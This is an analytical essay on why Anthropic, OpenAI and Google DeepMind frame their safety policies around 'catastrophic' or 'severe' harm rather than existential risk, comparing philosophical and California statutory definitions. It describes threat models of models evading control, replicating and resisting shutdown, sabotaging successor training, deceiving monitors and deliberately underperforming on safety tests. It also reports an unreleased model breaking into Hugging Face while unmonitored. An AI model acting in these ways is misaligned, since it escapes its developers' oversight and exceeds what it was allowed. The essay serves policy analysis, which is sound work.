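# Why AI labs write their safety policies about "catastrophic" rather than existential risk

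## What "catastrophic" and "existential" mean

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three leading AI developers, each publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous abilities the company tests its models for and what safeguards those abilities require. These policies address "catastrophic risk" or "severe harm". The companies' leaders have also said publicly that AI could cause human extinction, which is one of a wider class of dangers that philosophers call existential risks. The policies mention existential risks mostly in footnotes or as examples, if they mention them at all.

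The best-known public warning, the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. German public broadcaster DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) dates its publication to 30 May 2023. The chief executives of all three companies signed it: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, also signed, as did Google DeepMind's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, and its co-founder Shane Legg. OpenAI's other signatories included Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, and the co-founders Ilya Sutskever, John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba.

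The sentence gives no probability or mechanism. In a short preamble, the organizers wrote that people can find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks of advanced AI, and that they hoped a succinct statement would overcome this.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), by contrast, is a voluntary framework for managing "catastrophic risks", while OpenAI (since April 2025) and Google DeepMind refer to "severe harm". Whether these are milder terms for the same danger or terms for a different one depends on how they are defined, and scholars and lawmakers have offered several definitions.

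### Existential risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave "existential risk" its standard meaning. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he defined it as a risk where the worst case would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth, or would "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

Bostrom reached this definition by sorting risks by scope and intensity. Scope is the size of the group at risk, which can be one person, a local population or all of humankind. Intensity is either "endurable", meaning the victims can recover or find ways to cope, or "terminal", meaning the harm kills or irreversibly cripples them. For example, a car theft is personal and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are both global and terminal.

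Some enormous disasters are not existential under this definition, because whether the harm is permanent matters more than how many people die. Bostrom's examples include a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasts for a decade. Both would be horrible, but humanity could eventually recover. He also excludes a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan, because it would not permanently thwart humankind's potential.

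Conversely, some existential disasters leave people alive. Bostrom called a sudden extinction a "bang" and listed a badly programmed superintelligence among its possible causes. In a "crunch", human life continues in some form, but humanity permanently loses the chance to develop much further. In two more categories, an advanced civilization arises but achieves only a tiny part of what was possible, or slowly loses the things people value.

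The philosopher Toby Ord later defined an existential risk more briefly, as one that threatens "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?* discusses this definition. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) divided the corresponding catastrophes into extinction, a permanent collapse of civilization, and an "unrecoverable dystopia", where civilization stays intact but locked into a terrible form.

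Philosophers have not settled the details of how to define an existential catastrophe. Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* discusses whether to judge one by how the future actually turns out or by how much the event worsens humanity's prospects at the time, and whether what is lost is potential or expected value (the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities). The choice makes little difference for extinction, but it could matter a good deal for a loss of control over AI, because people might in principle regain control later by luck.

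### Global catastrophic risk

"Global catastrophic risk" is a broader term that also covers disasters humanity may survive and recover from. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, used it loosely for any risk that might inflict "serious damage to human well-being on a global scale". They conceded that the term has no sharp definition and gave rough figures instead. They would not count a disaster that killed 10,000 people or cost $10 billion, such as a major earthquake, but they would count one that killed 10 million or cost $10 trillion, even if some region escaped unharmed. They deliberately left the range between those figures vague.

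By this standard, global catastrophes have happened many times. The editors' list includes the Black Death, the Spanish flu and the two world wars. No existential catastrophe has happened, and the editors concluded that any precautions against one have to come beforehand, because nobody could recover from it and learn from the experience.

Bostrom and Cirkovic treated existential risks as an especially severe subset of global catastrophic risks. This classification relies on the loose definition, which concerns harm to well-being and includes "worldwide tyrannies" among its examples, rather than on the death figures. They also acknowledged that people with different values disagree about how much worse an existential catastrophe would be than a recoverable one, because the answer depends on how much weight they give to people who might live in the future. Someone who gives those people little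 weight will see a much smaller gap between a disaster that kills almost everyone and one that kills everyone.

### California's legal definition

"Catastrophic risk", without "global", now has a statutory meaning in California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters. The state enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, has the full text in its entry *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The act applies to "frontier models", those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk.

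The definition has two parts, and a risk must meet both. The first is a threshold of harm. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident. The second part restricts what the model does in that incident. It must do at least one of these things:

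- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The act excludes risks from information already publicly accessible in a similar form, from lawful federal government activity, and from harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

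The threshold of 50 deaths is far below those in scholarly usage. Bostrom and Cirkovic gave 10,000 deaths as too few to count and 10 million as clearly enough. An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The figure marks the point at which lawmakers wanted companies to have a plan and report on it, and neither 50 nor 100 comes from the theory of existential risk.

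### How one kind of risk leads to the other

A global catastrophe becomes existential if humanity never recovers from it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, expressed this as an identity. Let C be a catastrophe on the scale of civilization in which AI plays a part, and let Q be the chance that humanity, given that C happens, still avoids every existential outcome. In short, Q is the chance of recovery. Then:

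P(C happens and the outcome is existential) = P(C) × (1 − Q)

This is the multiplication rule of probability, so it holds whatever the numbers are and wherever one draws the boundary of C. Showing that the catastrophe causes the existential outcome requires a separate argument. Sienicki and Sienicki count three existential endpoints: extinction, permanent loss of the capacity to sustain a viable civilization, and permanent loss of meaningful human influence over the future. Recovery means avoiding all three, and Q is the chance of that. Survivors would not have to rebuild today's institutions to count as having recovered.

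Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a global catastrophe from AI this century is 10% and the chance of recovering from it is 95%. The chance of an existential outcome by this route is then 0.10 × (1 − 0.95) = 0.005, or 0.5%. Halving the chance of catastrophe to 5% would halve the result to 0.25%, and so would raising the chance of recovery to 97.5%.

On this arithmetic, a company that works only on preventing catastrophes also reduces existential risk, but Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an intervention can change which catastrophes remain possible. If safeguards in the example stopped half of all catastrophes, but only ones from which humanity would have recovered anyway, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 5% and the chance of recovering from the remaining ones would fall to 90%. The existential risk would still be 0.5% (5% × 10%).

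The identity also covers only existential outcomes that follow a catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki add a second term for those that occur without one. In their main example, people and institutions gradually hand over decisions to automated systems, each time for sensible reasons, until they have no realistic way to take the decisions back. If the chance of such an outcome were 1% in the same illustration, the total existential risk would be 1.5%, and two-thirds of it would involve no catastrophe.

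### Four invented events

The table below applies the definitions to particular cases, where their differences are easiest to see. The SB 53 column assumes that a frontier model materially contributes to the event and that no exclusion applies.

| Event | Existential? | Global catastrophe? | Catastrophic under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cyberattack kills 60 people | No | No | Yes, if the model acts without meaningful human oversight or evades control |
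| An attack kills 5,000 people | No | No | Yes, if the model gives expert-level help with a listed weapon, or kills without meaningful human oversight, or evades control |
| A pandemic kills 20 million people | No, provided humanity recovers | Yes | Yes, if the model gives expert-level help in making or releasing the pathogen as a weapon |
| Humans permanently lose control to AI systems and nobody dies | Yes, if the loss drastically curtails humanity's potential | Yes on the loose definition, though the death toll is zero | Only if a single incident also seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage or loss |

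Whether the cyberattack counts as catastrophic under SB 53 depends on the model's conduct. If a human hacker directs the model at each step, and the model stays under the control of its developer and user, the same 60 deaths fall outside the definition. The attack that kills 5,000 would be among the worst acts of violence in peacetime, and its death toll is a hundred times the legal threshold, but it is still too small to meet Bostrom and Cirkovic's threshold.

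Twenty million deaths, roughly a quarter of one percent of the world's population, would plainly be a global catastrophe, but humanity could recover, as it did from the Spanish flu. A natural pandemic of the same size would also be a global catastrophe, but SB 53 would not cover it. However, SB 53 sets a minimum level of harm and no maximum. If someone used a frontier model's expert help to build a pathogen that killed everyone, the event would meet all three definitions. A policy that uses California's definition of "catastrophic risk" can therefore cover extinction without mentioning it.

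Loss of control shows how the two concepts differ. It could be one of Bostrom's crunches or one of Ord's dystopias, and Sienicki and Sienicki note that large, healthy populations could remain permanently disempowered. Deciding whether a particular loss of control is existential still requires a value judgment. People delegate decisions all the time, and someone who thinks humans could flourish indefinitely under benign machine rule may deny that humanity's potential would be lost. But if the loss is permanent and leaves a poor future, the event is existential under both philosophers' definitions, even if nobody dies.

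California's legislators named loss of control in the act's opening findings, next to AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks, and made evasion of control one of the three kinds of conduct in the definition. But they tied that conduct to deaths, injuries or property damage. The act also requires companies to report "critical safety incidents", which include a loss of control only where it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count as an incident without hurting anyone, but only if the deception demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk, which is defined by the same thresholds. A definition based on casualties leaves out some existential risks. Lowering the threshold to a single death would not fix this, because the fourth event would still involve no casualties.

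## Anthropic: "catastrophic risk" from Core Views to the current policy

The first version of Anthropic's safety framework, from September 2023, defined catastrophic risk by casualties and gave thousands of deaths as an example. Later versions dropped this definition, and since February 2026 a footnote has named "existential threats" as one of the things the term covers.

### Core Views, March 2023

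Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published on 8 March, six months before the company had a safety framework, gives two reasons to worry about AI. The first is technical. People may build a system that is much more competent than human experts but has goals that conflict with human interests, and they would struggle to notice its errors, just as a novice at chess struggles to spot a grandmaster's bad moves. Anthropic wrote that the consequences "could be dire". The second is social. Rapid progress in AI would disrupt employment, economies and the balance of power within and between nations, and these disruptions "could be catastrophic in their own right". Elsewhere in the essay, Anthropic describes the result of getting it wrong as "disastrous".

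The essay does not use the words "existential" or "extinction", although Dario and Daniela Amodei signed the one-sentence statement on extinction less than three months later. Anthropic also did not specify how much harm would make an outcome catastrophic, or give a numerical probability of such an outcome. The essay's only numerical probability, "greater than 10%", is in a footnote and is the company's estimate of the chance of broadly human-level AI within a decade.

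Anthropic did not claim to know how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe, and it described three scenarios:

- In the optimistic scenario, safety failures have very little chance of causing a catastrophe, because existing training techniques already largely work. The main risks are larger versions of today's problems, such as toxic output and deliberate misuse, together with the effects of automation and shifts in international power.
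- In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is a possible or even plausible outcome, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it.
- In the pessimistic scenario, AI safety is "an essentially unsolvable problem". People cannot control a system that is broadly more intelligent than they are, or dictate its values, "and so we must not develop or deploy very advanced AI systems".

This scale measures how difficult the problem is, not how bad a failure would be, and Anthropic calls failure "catastrophic" throughout. If nobody could control a system smarter than everybody, the loss of control could clearly be permanent and therefore count as existential, but Anthropic did not say whether humanity could recover from it.

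Anthropic said that in the pessimistic case it would collect evidence that safety techniques cannot prevent catastrophe, and "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could stop the development of dangerous systems. Because a pessimistic world might look just like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist, the company concluded that it should always act as though it might be in the pessimistic scenario unless it had sufficient evidence to the contrary. It also announced that it planned to commit not to develop models beyond a certain level of capability unless it could meet safety standards. Those commitments became the Responsible Scaling Policy.

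### Version 1.0: thousands of deaths

In version 1.0 of the policy, effective 19 September 2023, Anthropic (2023) defined catastrophic risks as "large-scale devastation" that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. Its examples were thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

A disaster that kills a few thousand people is too small to be a global catastrophe by Bostrom and Cirkovic's rough figures, while damage of hundreds of billions of dollars falls in the range they left vague. Anthropic's figures for deaths and damage are both far above those California later put into law.

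A footnote added that "the long tail of catastrophes could be significantly worse than even this". The definition therefore set a rough minimum for harm and no maximum, so human extinction would have met it. But the same footnote excluded "broader societal processes where AI may play an indirect role", which Anthropic called important but outside the document's scope. This left out much of the second worry in Core Views, about disruption to economies and power structures. It also left out existential outcomes that arrive without any single disaster, such as the gradual handover of decisions to machines that Sienicki and Sienicki describe.

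Version 1.0 sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous pathogens. Anthropic placed its model at the time, Claude 2, at ASL-2, meaning it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but did not yet pose a risk of catastrophe. An ASL-3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs that it could copy itself and operate without human help.

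Anthropic offered only "an early guess" about ASL-4. Such a model might cause millions of deaths if released without safeguards, or it might be able to replicate, gather resources and avoid shutdown indefinitely, though people could still stop it with a focused effort. Anthropic thought a model that could survive long-term against "concerted human resistance" might rank above ASL-4, but it did not try to define any higher levels.

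An irreversible loss of control therefore belonged to a level higher than any Anthropic was ready to sketch. The company said it focused its testing on the sources of catastrophe that it thought most likely to arise first and for which it expected to be able to design reasonable assessments. That explains why it tested some dangers before others, but Anthropic did not present it as a reason for writing "catastrophic" rather than "existential".

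Version 1.0 mentions humanity's survival once, in a list of measures for ASL-2 models. Anthropic committed to forbidding, among other uses, generating content that could cause severe risks to "the continued existence of humankind". This rule applies to customers, and none of the capability thresholds depends on it.

### From figures to a "plain meaning"

Anthropic had issued nine versions of the policy by July 2026. The table compares four of them.

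| Version | Definition of "catastrophic risk" | Highest threshold for weapons | Where humanity's survival comes up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Large-scale devastation that a model directly causes, such as thousands of deaths | A model whose release without safeguards could cause millions of deaths (a guess at ASL-4) | A ban on certain uses |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | None | Substantial help to a moderately resourced state weapons program | A ban on certain uses |
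| 3.0 (February 2026) | Risks of the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats | Significant help with weapons far more damaging than COVID-19 | The definition |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Same as 3.0 | Expertise for weapons as damaging as COVID-19, or worse | The definition |

Anthropic had already removed the figures from the introduction by version 2.0, in October 2024. That introduction described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models "capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, but did not say how much harm that meant. Version 2.2 has a glossary of twelve terms that does not include "catastrophic risk".

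Instead of a definition, these versions had capability thresholds, which Anthropic described in version 2.2 as its current understanding of "the most pressing catastrophic risks". One was the ability to help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Another was the ability to raise a team with the skills of new biology PhDs to roughly the level of a world-class state bioweapons program. Two more concerned automating AI research. The thresholds specified what a model would have to be able to do, but not how many people would have to be in danger. A chemical weapon that might kill dozens and a pathogen that might kill millions could both fall under the first threshold.

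The current definition dates from version 3.0 of the policy, a complete rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026, and is unchanged in version 3.4. In the first footnote, Anthropic defines "catastrophic risk" broadly as the risk of the worst harms that advanced AI might do, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic uses the term "in its plain meaning" and does not adopt any statutory definition. It addresses the requirements of laws with specific thresholds, such as California's SB 53, in separate documents.

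The footnote's timing and placement suggest that it is there mainly for legal reasons. Version 3.0 was the first version after SB 53 became law, and the footnote is attached to a sentence about keeping the policy focused rather than expanding it to cover "every obligation we face". In a post about the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) named its Frontier Compliance Framework as the separate document for legal requirements. It also gave reasons for the new version, including that tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold and that governments had acted slowly, but it did not explain why it used the word "catastrophic".

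The footnote makes existential risk a kind of catastrophic risk, as Bostrom and Cirkovic did. It also seems to raise the minimum harm that counts as catastrophic. A few thousand deaths would have qualified under version 1.0, but they would hardly be among "the most severe potential harms" or destabilize global systems. However, "plain meaning" is a loose standard, since in ordinary English people can recover from a catastrophe. The thresholds give a better idea of what Anthropic means.

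### The scale of harm in the current thresholds

Version 3.4 has four thresholds. The one for known chemical and biological weapons has the lowest bar for harm. It covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". Anthropic gives no figure for those damages.

The threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons does have a minimum scale. A footnote specifies weapons that could cause events "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19", a pandemic that killed millions of people and from which humanity recovered. The threshold therefore covers global catastrophes that humanity would survive. It again has no maximum, so a pathogen that could kill everyone would also qualify.

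Version 3.0 set a higher bar for harm, requiring damage "far beyond" that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Anthropic revised this threshold in version 3.3, in May 2026, "to better track the threat model of concern", according to its list of versions. The revised threshold requires less harm but, in one respect, more ability. Under version 3.0, a model had to be able to significantly help threat actors, such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing. Under version 3.4, it must be able to stand in for one of the world's leading specialists, of whom there might be hundreds, and enable a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs to design and deploy a weapon from beginning to end.

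The threshold closest to existential risk concerns misaligned AI systems, meaning ones with goals their developers did not intend. It covers systems that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly cause, through sabotage, "irreversibly and substantially higher odds" of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic thinks that, in the near term, such sabotage is most likely inside AI companies, where a model that helps build its successor could tamper with the successor's training and with the evidence people use to judge the successor's safety.

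Such sabotage can meet the threshold without hurting anyone. Suppose a model hides a flaw in its successor's training and so raises the chance of a global catastrophe from 2% to 6%. If nobody can undo the change, this is the kind of sabotage the threshold describes. It has caused no deaths, injuries or property damage, so it would not by itself be a catastrophe under SB 53. Anthropic is judging the event by how much it worsens humanity's prospects at the time, which is one of the two approaches Greaves distinguishes for existential catastrophes.

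The word "irreversibly" also recalls Bostrom's test of permanence, but here it describes the rise in the odds of a later catastrophe rather than the catastrophe itself. That catastrophe need only be global, and humanity might recover from it. In the identity from Sienicki and Sienicki, the threshold depends on a rise in P(C), the chance of a catastrophe, and does not depend on Q, the chance of recovery.

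The remaining threshold is for models that could automate or dramatically accelerate research in fields such as weapons, energy, robotics and AI itself. For now Anthropic tests only for AI research. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress reaches twice its normal rate, plausibly in part because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. At that rate, two years of progress would happen in one. If more computing power and better algorithms normally make training 9 times more effective in a year, they would instead make it 81 (9 × 9) times more effective. The threshold has no minimum number of deaths. Anthropic is concerned that such acceleration could threaten international security, upset the global balance of power and make all the other dangers "develop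 very quickly".

The consequences of crossing a threshold have also changed. In version 1.0, Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release whenever its safeguards fell behind its models. Version 3.4 separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it cannot commit on its own to the industry-wide recommendations. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It does promise to delay development as needed if it has a highly capable model and a clear lead, but only for as long as it believes the lead is significant. It also promises a delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety. That delay would last until Anthropic's own precautions were at least as good as theirs. Outside these two situations,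 it would "strongly consider" a pause. Version 3.4 has no equivalent to the unconditional "must not" that ended the pessimistic scenario in Core Views.

Anthropic applies the policy in periodic assessments of its own models. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, "catastrophic harm" covers the results of both reversible and irreversible threats from misaligned models. The company assesses the two kinds of threat separately, so it draws the distinction that the concept of existential risk depends on, but it calls the results of both "catastrophic". It states the likelihoods in its headline claims in words. For example, Anthropic considers undetected severe, pervasive misalignment "very unlikely", and thinks its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm if such misalignment exists.

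### What Dario Amodei says

The chief executive's latest essay uses language closer to the policy's than to the extinction statement's. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) begins with AI's "serious risks" and its capacity for "great ill". Its examples are a cyberattack, a biological weapon and the loss of control of a model, which closely match the kinds of conduct listed in SB 53.

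Amodei offers no probability of disaster in this opening argument. He argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it, and he thinks some people are fundamentally wrong to imagine building AI as rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of a terrible result. He believes people can make the risks very small with the right choices. If he is right, a single percentage for the chance of disaster means little without an assumption about how carefully people will act.

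A forecast Amodei made in September 2026 does contain numbers. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he warned AI might be able, in the next six to 12 months, to direct a swarm of agents powerful enough to seize control of the whole internet. The figures are an estimate of when AI might gain this ability, and don't cover how likely it is to be used or how many people would suffer if it were.

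Amodei's position on stopping AI development combines two parts of Core Views. He calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe AI was possible, which is the condition that defined the pessimistic scenario. Otherwise, he wants to slow down during what he calls "this most treacherous stretch of the journey". *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up.

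### What Anthropic tells investors

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed its S-1, the document a company submits to the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it first sells shares to the public. The law requires an S-1 to disclose risks to investors. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that one of the risks Anthropic disclosed is that its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

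The list of risks is unusually long. Ortutay counts 93 pages out of 335, against 38 out of more than 250 for SpaceX. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts the section at about 69,800 words, more than four times the length of the one in Meta's filing. Many of the pages concern ordinary matters such as keeping key staff and complying with regulations, so the section's length is a poor guide to how much weight the company gives to existential risk. Anthropic presents even the more dramatic risks partly as commercial ones. It warns that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, and that the results "could adversely affect our business".

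The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who often writes about AI risk, thinks the filing understates the danger. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) says the filing mentions existential risk "briefly only in the passive voice" and treats aligning AI mostly as a prosaic problem. He thinks the company wants to claim a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business.

Still, the phrase Nolan quotes, "catastrophic or existential", is more direct than anything in the safety framework because it names existential risk separately. In the framework, existential risk is an example of catastrophic risk, which readers learn only from a footnote.

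## OpenAI and Google DeepMind: "severe harm" with and without a number

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both say their current safety frameworks are about "severe harm". OpenAI defines this as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Google DeepMind gives no number, and in a research paper it left the borderline cases for society to judge. The word "existential" appears in neither framework, although OpenAI used it in its first framework.

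### OpenAI's changing definitions

OpenAI's first safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), covered "catastrophic risk". In a footnote, OpenAI defined this as any risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or "the severe harm or death of many individuals". The definition included existential risk but was not limited to it. OpenAI included existential risk in its definition more than two years before Anthropic did.

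Aleksander Mądry, who led the team responsible for the framework, described "catastrophic" as covering both existential risks and lesser disasters. In a talk, *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, he said the team's work concerned not only existential risks but "anything that is merely catastrophic, whatever catastrophic means for you".

In April 2025, the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced "catastrophic risk" with "severe harm". It kept the figure of hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, changed "many individuals" to "thousands of people", and dropped the reference to existential risk. "Catastrophic risk" still appears in one place, apparently left over from the first version: an appendix about the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that recommends safeguards to OpenAI's leadership.

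The new definition is stricter about deaths, even though "severe" sounds milder than "catastrophic". "Many individuals" could have meant a hundred people, which would now fall far short of the threshold. The new figures match the examples in Anthropic's first definition of catastrophic risk, from 2023. The two companies have given the same amount of harm different names, so the choice between "severe" and "catastrophic" reveals little about how much harm a company has in mind.

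OpenAI has said it set the threshold high to give the worst risks "attention commensurate with their magnitude". It gave no reason in the framework for replacing "catastrophic risk" with "severe harm", although the list of twelve changes uses the new term. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes the update as bringing "a sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most".

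The 2025 definition still covers extinction without the word "existential" because, like Anthropic's first definition, it has no upper limit. But removing the word affects existential outcomes without casualties, such as people permanently losing control to AI systems. That would have counted as an existential risk under the 2023 definition even if nobody died. Under the 2025 definition, it counts only if it also gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

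In May 2026 OpenAI added a third document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company complies with California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its risks of "severe harm" include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. A risk of 60 deaths can therefore count as a risk of severe harm in this document, although the Preparedness Framework sets the threshold for the same term at thousands.

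OpenAI acknowledges a mismatch, noting that the Preparedness Framework "may use different definitions of catastrophic risk", but the current version of that framework doesn't define catastrophic risk. When it announced the legal document, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. OpenAI therefore chose the higher threshold itself, while the lower one comes from legislators.

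The three documents also differ in which dangers they cover:

| OpenAI document | Harm in the definition | Existential risk in the definition | Models that escape human control | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First framework (December 2023) | Hundreds of billions of dollars, or severe harm to or death of many people | Named | Tracked | Tracked |
| Version 2 (April 2025) | Hundreds of billions of dollars, or death or grave injury of thousands | Not named | Mostly a subject for research | Left to other policies |
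| Legal framework (May 2026) | Includes over 50 deaths or $1 billion in a single incident | Not named | A category of its own | A category of its own, as "harmful manipulation" |

### Five criteria for tracking a risk

Version 2 has "Tracked Categories", which are the abilities OpenAI tests for and prepares safeguards against. To qualify, an ability must create a risk that meets five criteria, which OpenAI based partly on Meta's framework:

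- **Plausible:** it is possible to identify a causal pathway by which frontier AI could lead to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests of abilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** at least one plausible scenario reaches the threshold in the definition.
- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or for that cost, with the tools available in about 2021.
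- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm immediately, or it is inevitable because nobody has a feasible remedy.

Biological weapons are one example. A model could give expert guidance to a person with basic technical training, who could then make a known pathogen they could not otherwise have made and use it in an attack. OpenAI can measure the relevant ability with questions about five stages of making a weapon, from the initial idea to its release. The comparison with 2021 separates what the model adds from what a determined person could already have found. An attack would also harm its victims immediately.

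OpenAI's plausibility criterion is fairly easy to meet, because it requires a causal story but not a probability. Many accounts of human extinction could meet it. The measurability criterion excludes more. For example, Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gradual handover of decisions to machines. This is plausible enough, but it depends on the choices of thousands of institutions, so it is hard to see what test of a single model would closely track the danger.

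OpenAI removed persuasion as a category. In 2023 the company worried about a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests, calling such a model "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states". In 2025 it wrote that persuasion risks did not fit its criteria, without saying which ones they failed, and that many of these risks needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It now deals with them through its usage rules and by investigating misuse.

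The last criterion comes closest to existential risk, since "irremediable" resembles Bostrom's requirement that the harm be permanent. But because the criterion uses "or", sudden harm also meets it, so a cyberattack that does immense damage in a day qualifies even if everyone has recovered a year later.

Each Tracked Category has two capability thresholds. At "High", a model significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing it. At "Critical", a model creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI also requires safeguards during development. For biological weapons, OpenAI associates the Critical level with "millions of deaths". Humanity could survive a global catastrophe on that scale, as it did COVID-19, which Anthropic's policy uses as a comparison.

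### Where loss of control fits

In the 2023 framework, loss of control came under "model autonomy". A model reached the Critical level if it could survive and copy itself in the outside world with minimal instructions, escape OpenAI's security, or do AI research entirely on its own. OpenAI thought that controlling an escaped model "would be very difficult", and that the model might adapt to attempts to shut it down. If a model still scored Critical after safeguards, the company would not develop it further.

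Version 2 divided this category, and AI research became a Tracked Category called "AI Self-improvement". A model is Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it speeds up progress fivefold for several months, so that an advance that took about 20 weeks in 2024 takes four. OpenAI worries that new abilities could then appear faster than its staff can oversee them, creating risks to "maintaining human control of the AI system itself". It would halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

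OpenAI made the ability to survive, replicate and resist shutdown a "Research Category", along with the abilities to undermine safeguards and to underperform deliberately on safety tests. It wrote that the threat models for autonomous replication were "not yet sufficiently mature" for full tracking, and the only response it lists for that ability is to convert it into a Tracked Category. The danger nearest to a permanent loss of control has therefore moved from a category that could stop development to one that mainly calls for more research.

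However, loss of control also comes up elsewhere in version 2. OpenAI requires safeguards against a misaligned model before any large-scale internal use of a system with High cyber ability. It also requires a report on such safeguards when a model has High ability in any Tracked Category and can carry out long attacks unaided.

Of OpenAI's two documents, only the legal framework has a full category for loss of control, even though its threshold of harm is lower. OpenAI defines loss of control there as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and sorts models into three tiers by their autonomy and capacity for deception. A model in the top tier could outperform leading experts on most complex projects, evade monitoring and gather resources despite active countermeasures. OpenAI calls most of this scheme exploratory.

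### The unfinished rewrite

OpenAI is now replacing version 2 of its framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company announced the rewrite on 18 August because the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. During testing, one of OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while nobody was monitoring the model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

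OpenAI's own post that day, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, also cited early evidence that the company's upcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that it had. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at that level in any category. OpenAI was still using version 2 of its framework, from April 2025, although it had written there that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical.

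As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version, so "severe harm" remains its current term. It is unknown whether existential risk will return to the definition.

OpenAI put much of loss of control aside in 2025 because its threat models were immature. Sixteen months later, one of OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. The breach was far from an existential event, but it gives OpenAI a concrete case from which to work out a causal pathway, which the plausibility criterion requires.

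### Google DeepMind: no number

The first version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, addresses "severe risks" without defining them. Google wrote of "harm of an exceptional magnitude" and "an incident of high severity", but gave no figures for deaths or damage. It built the framework around capability thresholds, which it calls "Critical Capability Levels". To set one, its researchers identify the main ways a model could cause harm, then work out the minimum abilities a model would need to cause harm in those ways.

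Version 1.0 had thresholds for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research, and Google described the dangers mainly as misuse by people. Even the autonomy threshold, for a model that can acquire resources and run copies of itself, was about what might happen if someone misused the model. Google left "systems acting adversarially against humans" for future versions.

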